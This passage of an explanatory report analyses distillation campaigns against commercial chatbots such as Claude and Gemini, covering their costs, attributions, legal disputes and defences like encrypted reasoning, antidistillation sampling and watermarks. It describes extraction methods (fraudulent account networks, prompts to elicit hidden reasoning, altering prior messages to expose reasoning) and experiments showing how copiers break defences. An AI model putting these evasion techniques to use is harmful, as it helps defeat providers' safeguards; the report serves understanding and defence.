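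The table leaves out the base model because the copier can download it for free. Training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1, takes 20,000 times as many operations as the fine-tuning run above. At the same GPU speed and rental price, it would take 500,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.7 million, not counting failed attempts.

Serving costs also rise with the size of the copy. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that a model's weights and working memory determine how many chips it needs. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone would fill 25 H100s, which would cost about $740,000 a year. Someone who needs the copy only occasionally could rent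 the machines by the hour.

### How this compares with building the target

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, or about $33 million a day. The list price of Alibaba's exchanges, $7.9 million, would cover about six hours of that spending.

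The comparison exaggerates how much a copier saves. Anthropic's spending covers several models and much research that may never lead to a product. It hasn't published the cost of training any single Claude model. Alibaba also paid for its own base models, researchers and reinforcement learning. An imitation trained on the answers may also fall well short of the original.

Some models also cost much less to train than Anthropic's total suggests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives a reported training cost of roughly $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, less than the list price of Alibaba's exchanges. But that figure originally covered only the final training run of R1's base model, not the experiments before it. Just Security also argues that DeepSeek's apparent efficiency came partly from distilling American models. So R1's low cost isn't good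 evidence of what a laboratory would have to spend without copying.

### When the target keeps changing

Anthropic released a new Opus model about every two months between February and September 2026. Opus 4.6 came out in February and Opus 4.7 in April. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) listed Opus 4.7 first on May 12, and its new list of May 27 began with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 followed on July 24 and Opus 5.5 in September. Alibaba collected answers from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 between May and July, and by the end of July Anthropic had released two newer versions, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

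The copy comes out later still, because the copier has to clean the answers, train on them and test the result. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to influence Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as a teacher, though it could help later models.

This delay costs money if the copier wants to sell the copy. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It also cites an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research company, that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, or by half roughly every four months. If the trend continues, a copier who takes four months longer than planned will be able to charge only about half as much for the same performance.

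Free, open models improve while the copier works. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, TechCentral.ie reports. The copier who collects 100,000 answers through one account at 860 a day needs almost four months for that step alone. By the time the copy is finished, an open model may perform as well as the target did when the project began. In that case, copying makes sense mainly for skills where open models are further behind, or for someone who needs the target's own behaviour.

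A copier who waits for a newer model can get a better teacher for less money. Anthropic charged a fifth less for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, so 100,000 exchanges that cost $5,250 in August cost $4,200 after the new model came out.

How quickly a copy loses its value depends on its purpose. A company that uses a copy for its own paperwork can keep using it after the provider releases a better model, because the copy still does the job just as well. But if a spammer has a private copy of a filter and the provider updates the original, the copy may approve messages that the real filter now blocks, so the spammer has to query the real filter again to find out what has changed.

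A copier can keep up by sending the same prompts to each new version of the target, but it has to pay for the answers and the training again. Five refreshes a year would cost about $21,000 in queries for the smaller project at Opus 5.5 prices, and about $40 million for one the size of Alibaba's at the older price. According to Boxmining, Anthropic saw the Chinese developer MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the latest Claude model as soon as that model launched.

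## Reported campaigns against commercial chatbots

Almost everything the public knows about attempts to copy the leading chatbots comes from the companies that sell them. These companies can see which accounts send which prompts, but they usually can't see what the senders do with the answers.

### February to June 2026

On February 12, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google thinks the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign while it was happening and protected the reasoning, so the sender may have got little of value from these attempts.

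Google didn't name the sender, but it said it often caught private companies and researchers around the world trying to copy its models. In 2025, it saw no direct attacks on its models by the state hacking groups it tracks.

OpenAI sent a memo to US lawmakers on the same day, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In it, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, and said that other Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would help them build competitors. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code for accessing American models.

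Anthropic followed on February 23, reporting over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It attributed more than 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers, and DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

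Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It had compared internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their platforms. Anthropic traced request data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the records.

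According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House found in a memorandum of April 23 that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns.

On June 10, Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about a much larger campaign. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, and said they had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5.

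### What the September figures count

In its September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic says the laboratories generally reached Claude through resellers and fraudulent accounts, since it doesn't sell the model in China. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each laboratory in its three disclosures.

| Company | February report | June letter | September report |
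|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million, April 22 to June 5 | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | – | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | No count |
| SenseTime | – | – | No count |

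Adding the two figures for Alibaba would count some exchanges from May 1 to June 5 twice. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5. That would be about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. Either Alibaba's daily traffic more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later recognised more of the earlier traffic as Alibaba's.

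*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy organisation, uses a much lower total of at least 44.8 million exchanges. That matches the sum of the 16 million in Anthropic's February report and the 28.8 million in its June letter. The two cover separate periods, so adding them counts nothing twice, but the total leaves out everything in the September report. SCSP warns that these numbers are a provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

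Some of the exchanges Anthropic counted may not have been used as training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of their own models. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way and saved at least some of the exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems and the environments in which it trains models. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's network carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell which company a request came from.

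OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt in July to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. On July 24 and 25, the company saw 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users, or about four requests per user. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users and stopped the activity by July 28.

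These numbers aren't directly comparable with Alibaba's much larger ones, because OpenAI counted requests of one suspicious kind over two days, while Anthropic counted exchanges of many kinds over weeks or months. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and didn't give a success rate or name the targeted models.

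OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but it couldn't tell whether a single group was behind all of it and didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no technical evidence for the attribution. When the reporter asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". Its public case against Moonshot is weaker than Anthropic's because Anthropic at least explained what kinds of clues it relied on.

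### The dates in the government's advisory

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

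The agencies may have intelligence that the AI companies lack, so the advisory could be valuable as independent confirmation. But some of the models it lists came out after the models they supposedly helped to train.

The clearest problem concerns DeepSeek. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, a date given by Thomas (2025), in *Challenger and Incumbent Tools for U.S.-China Tech Competition*. At most three of the twelve were available by then:

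| Model on the advisory's list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if it means GPT-4.1 mini |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano", presumably GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
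| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" for the later versions too, but that would explain only some of the dates. V3.2 came out in December 2025, late enough for every model on the list to have contributed. But DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025, before Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 came out. The last three were released in August and September, after the period the advisory covers, which ends in mid-2025.

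The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models that MiniMax distilled to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. The agencies may again have meant a later version, such as M2.1.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free, so Moonshot could have distilled it without an OpenAI account and without deceiving anyone. This suggests that the agencies listed every American model whose outputs they believed Moonshot had used, whether or not the use was improper.

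The advisory's most disputed claim is that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on July 16, 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* reports that the US Commerce Department restricted Fable on June 12 and that Anthropic responded by switching it off worldwide. Washington reversed the decision soon afterwards (Thorbecke, 2026, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*). Moonshot would therefore have had to collect Fable's answers before the shutdown or in the few weeks between the end of the shutdown and K3's launch.

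That is possible, because fine-tuning on collected answers can take only days. But Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to influence K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim either. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the attempt it then describes was Zhipu's. Most of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus. The government may have other evidence about Fable, but Anthropic hasn't published any.

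The advisory's lists are therefore poor evidence of which model helped to train which, though this doesn't show that the campaigns didn't happen. The lists also add less to the companies' own accounts than one might expect from an advisory with three agencies' names on it.

### Sending queries, training on the answers, and catching up

Accusations of copying often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that a laboratory sent the queries, that it trained on the answers, and that its model is good because of them.

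Providers have records of the queries, so the evidence that someone sent them is stronger than the evidence of who did and why. Students, professors and ordinary programmers in China also use resellers to reach Claude. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Thorbecke it is probably overblown to think that all these accounts are engaged in systematic distillation. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) notes that the evidence for attributing these attacks has come from the accusers' own investigations, and wants an independent body to be able to verify an attack before the government punishes a foreign company for it.

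Showing that a laboratory trained on a chatbot's answers requires knowing what happened on the laboratory's own computers. Anthropic says that Alibaba converted Claude's answers into fine-tuning data and used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain in detail how it knows this. It probably knows partly because the laboratories did some of the work with Claude itself. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could see some work that would normally be private.

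The finished models provide other clues. After K3's release, people shared a screenshot in which it called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed the model's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones.

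A model that often calls itself Claude has probably trained on text that Claude wrote. But Claude's answers are all over the internet, and a developer can pick them up by accident or buy them from someone else. The model's use of the name is therefore better evidence that it trained on Claude's text than of how Moonshot got that text. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers were unconvinced at the time. They pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation, and some drew attention to K3's technical innovations.

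The claim that copying explains how good the Chinese models are has the least evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. But Liu and colleagues' experiments with larger query budgets showed that the number of queries is weak evidence of how much a model improved.

Benchmark scores can't separate the Chinese companies' own progress from gains due to distillation, according to SCSP. It compares the best American and Chinese models on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. Reading approximate values from a chart, SCSP puts the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 the lead had grown again to about 9 points. It therefore grew during part of the period when, by the agencies' account, the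 copying was going on. It might have grown faster without the copying, but the index can't show that.

Fedasiuk argues that distillation explains less of China's recent progress than many people in Washington would like to believe. In this account, R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot did its own work on teams of cooperating agents. Distillation helped Chinese laboratories get started on reasoning, and blocking it would slow their progress but not end it.

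A direct test of how much the target's answers helped would be to train the same base model with and without them and compare the results. The accused companies could do this, but outsiders don't have their data. The closest substitute is Anthropic's own research on distillation, which makes it plausible that Claude's answers helped Qwen a good deal. How much they helped would still depend on Qwen's base model, Alibaba's other data and its reinforcement learning.

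### Denials and the argument that everyone does it

Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial could be true even if its staff sent millions of queries to Claude, as long as the answers contributed little to K3. The Chinese government had already called such complaints by American companies "groundless", The Insider reports. Alibaba didn't immediately respond when reporters asked about the June letter.

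Another reply is that distillation is normal. Thorbecke reports that Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, told a federal court in 2026 that it was "standard practice" and something "generally all the AI companies do". The accusers partly agree. Anthropic and the three agencies call distillation a legitimate technique. According to the legal research organisation LawAI, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, calls its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models. LawAI still thinks some Chinese developers have gone well beyond ordinary practice.

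How the laboratories got access, and on what scale, remains in dispute. The law is also unsettled. Tiwari (2026) argues in *Learning or Extraction?* that distilling a competitor's model is "not obviously illegal". US copyright requires a human author, so it doesn't protect a chatbot's answers. A provider can sue a customer for breaking its terms of service, but the terms don't bind someone who buys the answers second-hand.

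Trade secret law might apply to copying a model through its answers. In *Compulife*, the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that it was improper to use a bot to collect more than any person could. Tiwari thinks courts would have to extend this reasoning before it covered a model's answers. Fedasiuk is more confident that trade secret law fits, arguing that access to these models is paid and restricted, and that the secret is the behaviour spread across millions of conversations, not any single answer. Fedasiuk also argues that using fabricated identities and systems built to avoid detection falls under US laws on computer fraud and wire fraud. Those laws might not cover someone who sends the same prompts without hiding their identity.

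The accusers also have their own interests. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to help American laboratories share information about threats, to close loopholes that let Chinese laboratories get advanced chips, and to penalise those that distil American models (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). Granting the second and third requests would directly hurt Anthropic's competitors. Its February report also argued for export controls on chips, which Anthropic has consistently supported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the White House memorandum as an attempt to keep access to advanced AI aligned with American interests.

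Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they made their later accusations, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. The share sales could have tempted the companies to exaggerate the campaigns, since theft would explain to investors why cheaper competitors are catching up, or to play them down, since investors would learn that competitors can copy the product. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well Anthropic can defend its lead.

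Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Music Business Worldwide discusses the letter alongside lawsuits in which music publishers say Anthropic copied song lyrics to train Claude. The publishers are seeking more than $3 billion in one of the cases, and Anthropic says its use was fair. It has also paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Fedasiuk replies that the authors could at least sue in an American court, whereas Anthropic has no court that could make Moonshot pay. The hypocrisy dispute affects who deserves sympathy, but not whether Anthropic counted the exchanges correctly.

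### Who has been able to do it

Every operator that Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies name is a company that already trains its own large models, so it had engineers, chips and working training systems before it sent the first query. According to Anthropic, Zhipu not only collected Claude's answers but also used Claude to write tasks and solutions, score training data and judge other models' answers. Kratsios says Moonshot built a sophisticated internal platform for distilling American models. At list price, the largest of these campaigns would probably have cost millions of dollars.

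This fits the view that copying a leading chatbot's broad skills takes a well-equipped laboratory. However, these companies wanted to compete with the best models, so copying something simpler may take fewer resources than they used. A smaller organisation with less skill and money might also have succeeded.

The way providers choose their cases overrepresents large operators. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it has found, not typical misuse. It also defines illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign", which excludes small copying projects, however well they work. Small projects are also harder to notice because providers look for large volumes of similar prompts from coordinated accounts.

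Published research shows that smaller projects happen too. The researchers who made s1 sent about 59,000 questions to Gemini, more than half the number of prompts in the campaign Google described. The public knows about s1 because the researchers published a paper, but a company that did the same thing to improve a product would have little reason to announce it. Google mentions frequent attempts by private companies and researchers, which suggests that there are many more such projects, but it doesn't say how many there are or how many produced a useful copy.

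The named cases are also all Chinese, while the private companies that Google caught were "all over the world". Part of the reason may be that Chinese laboratories copy more. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory breaks Anthropic's rules by using the model at all and has to disguise its access, while an American or European competitor can open an ordinary account. US officials are also much more interested in Chinese copiers than in others.

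It is unclear why state-backed hackers are absent from the reported copying campaigns. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw several state-backed groups use Gemini to research targets and write phishing messages, so they had access to the model. They may have lacked the skills or computers to copy it, or they may have had no use for a copy because the original was already helping them with their work.

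## Defences that raise the cost of copying

A provider's defences can only make answers harder to collect, make them less useful for training, or make the finished copy easier to trace, because the provider can't stop a customer from training on answers it has already received.

### Limits on accounts and queries

A rate limit makes copying take longer or require more accounts. If a copier needs 116 days to collect 100,000 answers through one account, halving that account's limit would mean waiting 233 days or opening a second account.

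Rate limits work only if opening accounts is difficult. A limit on each account can stop someone working alone, but it barely slows a copier who uses a network of fraudulent accounts. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says that copiers use networks controlling hundreds of thousands of these accounts, with false identities and stolen payment methods. AI News recommends stricter identity checks for educational accounts, which it describes as a common vulnerability.

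Providers can also refuse whole groups of customers. In September 2025, Anthropic barred all companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Within hours, Zhipu offered Claude's customers a kit for switching to Zhipu's model.

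The ban didn't keep out the laboratories that Anthropic accused in 2026. They generally went through cheap resellers and fraudulent accounts, so the ban may not have raised what they paid for queries. But it left them dependent on accounts that Anthropic could close at any time.

### Interrupting a campaign

A single prompt from a copier usually looks ordinary. AI News explains that a pattern appears when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

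Anthropic says it often bans the accounts used in a copying campaign within two hours of its start, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. An account that sends 860 queries a day can send only about 72 in two hours, so collecting 100,000 answers would take about 1,400 accounts. Failed attempts can also cost money, because Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks since September 24, 2026, CNN Chile reports.

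Outside researchers have tested simpler detectors. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark also compared query budgets, tested ten defences: three traffic detectors, three methods that alter answers, three watermarks and one fingerprint. They used 1,000 queries for each copying method. The detectors checked the queries in batches of 50 for differences from ordinary traffic.

| Detector | QEDKS batches flagged | SeqKD batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
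|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

The detectors MMD and SEAT recognised all the traffic from QEDKS, which builds its own questions, but almost none from SeqKD, which draws on a fixed set of prompts. Success against one copying method is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch another. The test also can't show how often the detectors would flag innocent customers, because a detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of four.

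These detectors used only the text of the queries. Anthropic also has technical data about the accounts, so it can probably recognise campaigns that the detectors would miss.

### Withholding scores and reasoning

Returning less information with each answer forces the copier to send more queries or accept a worse copy. Hiding confidence scores increased the number of queries needed to copy the simple models of 2016, but it barely protected the later film-review classifier.

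Reasoning traces matter more for chatbots. Anthropic calls them the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning it sends to customers, whose programs return it with the next message so that Claude has the full context.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the customer has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before one of these blocks. Anthropic says that copiers commonly make such changes to get at the reasoning. The rule covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On four models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use its reasoning.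 This makes it harder for copiers to continue from a new account after a ban.

This also affects honest developers. Many programs shorten or edit long conversations, and some of these programs now need rewriting. Developers can instead let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for.

### How antidistillation sampling works

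A provider that shows its model's reasoning can try to make that text bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the target model picks each token. The provider doesn't know which base model a copier will use, so it uses a small stand-in model, called the proxy.

The provider measures the proxy's loss on the skill it wants to protect, such as mathematics. It then calculates the gradient $g$, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters $\theta$ would increase that loss fastest. It saves a second version of the proxy with the parameters shifted by a tiny step $\epsilon$ in that direction. This damaged proxy is slightly worse at that skill than the intact one.

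Whenever the target is about to write a token, the provider runs both versions of the proxy and gives every possible token $t$ a harm score:

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{\ln p(t; \theta + \epsilon g) - \ln p(t; \theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The score is positive if the damaged proxy gives the token a higher probability than the intact one does. Training on such a token should push a model towards the damaged version. The target then picks its next token with probability proportional to

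$$p_T(t)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(t)},$$

where $p_T(t)$ is the target's own probability for the token, $\tau$ is the usual temperature setting and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. With $\lambda = 0$, the target answers normally.

For example, suppose $\tau = 1$ and the target gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "thus" 0.4. If $\lambda\Delta$ is −0.5 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus", their weights become 0.36 and 0.66, and the target writes "thus" 64% of the time instead of 40%, which a reader would hardly notice. But a nonsensical token with a probability of one in 10,000 and a $\lambda\Delta$ of 9 would have a weight of 0.81, higher than that of either sensible word. At high strengths, the method can therefore fill answers with gibberish.

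Savani and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the copier's base. When the defence lowered the target's accuracy to 70%, copies trained on its traces did worse than the base model did without that training. Making the target's choices more random gave the same protection but cut its accuracy to 20%.

Ordinary users still got much worse answers. At about 71% accuracy, one answer to a problem about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" repeated and a claim to handle only "XML-RPC requests", then solved the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also found incoherent, mixed-language reasoning before correct answers, and argues that researchers should measure readability as well as accuracy.

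The method also takes extra compute, because the provider must run two proxies for every token. Two 3-billion-parameter proxies add roughly 86% to the operations of a 7-billion-parameter target, but only about 6% to those of a target with 100 billion active parameters.

### Later tests of altered answers

The original experiment assumed a passive copier, who asks each question once and trains on the answer. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, used the same models with more realistic copiers. They looked at settings that left the target at least 70% accurate on school mathematics. In the original experiment, the copy's accuracy fell by about 40% in these settings, while the target's fell by 20%.

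Preparing the data with a little care removed much of that protection and took no extra queries. The copy then outperformed its base model at all of these settings. When the copier also made at least twice as many queries as there were problems, the copy recovered almost all of its accuracy at the three mildest settings. For such a copier, those settings do little more than double the query bill, for example from $4,200 to $8,400 for the 100,000 answers from Opus 5.5.

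At the stronger settings, Libon and colleagues gave the copier only as many queries as an honest customer would need to get correct answers from the weakened target. That was enough for a nearly complete recovery. The defence therefore has a serious weakness, because it burdens honest customers about as much as copiers.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the method at three strengths on small Qwen models and found that it breaks easily after reinforcement learning. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates other ways of altering answers, but only against a naive copier. Its results are an upper bound on how effective the defences are, not a lower bound as the paper states, because a more skilled copier can only do better.

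Liu and colleagues tested whether protection against one copying method carries over to others. Besides antidistillation sampling, they tried DOGe, which retrains part of a model so that copies learn less from its answers, and Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each answer before the customer sees it. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on six tests.

| Copying method | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
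|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The protection mostly didn't carry over. Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS copy's accuracy by 3.5 points and its fidelity score from 0.14 to −0.07, but the SODA copy became slightly more accurate. The QEDKS copy was still more accurate than a SeqKD copy made without the defence. Trace Rewriting lowered all three scores by less than a point each, and differences that small may be chance. The target, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, doesn't write long reasoning traces, so the benchmark may understate how well antidistillation sampling protects models that do.

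Newer methods are designed to do less damage to the text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes one that alters only a few influential parts of each trace and takes into account whether a copier would notice the changes. It also describes LADS, which makes the answers to similar prompts from different accounts share the same random choices, so extra accounts would presumably bring the copier less new information.

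Some providers already alter what their models receive or return. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that Anthropic's API silently added made-up tool descriptions to some sessions.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

If a copier succeeds anyway, the provider may still want to prove that its model was copied. Evidence can arise by accident, as when a copy calls itself Claude, but a watermark is meant to create it deliberately.

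Radioactivity, one of the watermarks that Liu and colleagues tested, uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to mark a quarter of the vocabulary at each position. It then raises the marked tokens' scores, making each about seven times as likely relative to the unmarked ones. A copy trained on enough of this text should learn to favour marked tokens. The provider can check for this preference by measuring whether the copy uses them more than a quarter of the time.

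In the benchmark, the Radioactivity test failed to distinguish a QEDKS copy trained on marked answers from one trained on unmarked answers. The probability of getting such a result by chance was 2.5 in 100 million for the first copy and 2.6 in 100 million for the second. Both figures look like conclusive proof of training on marked answers, so a provider relying on this test would have accused a developer whose model had never seen one.

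Another watermark, ADFP, left no meaningful signal in any copy. The signal from a third, GINSEW, rose for two copying methods and fell for the other. Liu and colleagues also tested copiers who tried to remove the watermarks. Only Radioactivity's signal weakened in every trial. All the copies became less faithful to the target, and some lost up to 11 points of accuracy.

A fingerprint leaves the model's answers unchanged. DuFFin, the one in the benchmark, puts multiple-choice questions to the target and the suspect model and counts how often they agree. Liu and colleagues tested it on three copies and four non-copies, models that hadn't been trained on the target's answers. The copy scored higher than the non-copy in only 2 of the 12 pairings, far worse than guessing. The highest score, 70.5% agreement, came from a non-copy made by the same company as the target.

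Neither kind of proof looks ready for use in court. Even reliable proof would come too late to prevent the copying, and would deter only copiers who fear lawsuits or losing customers.

### Anthropic's October figures

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported "early evidence" in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune describes three parts to these defences: controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent offenders.

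*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. This restates the same reduction, so it isn't separate evidence. The figure covers hidden reasoning, so copiers may still be collecting ordinary answers in large numbers.

If a copier sent the same requests and got a tenth to a hundredth as much reasoning, each usable trace would cost 10 to 100 times as much, and a $4,200 dataset would cost $42,000 to $420,000. But part of the fall may have come from copiers losing their accounts or going elsewhere, in which case the cost of each trace rose less.

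The figures are Anthropic's own claims, and the company can count only the extraction it recognises. CNN Chile reports that the company also said it expects a permanent game of cat and mouse and hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the defences. In February, its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, had said there was no immediate "silver bullet", according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

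The defences cost Anthropic money, which is one reason to take the claim seriously. The company says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At Opus 5.5's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million to $20 million.

### Customers who get blocked by mistake

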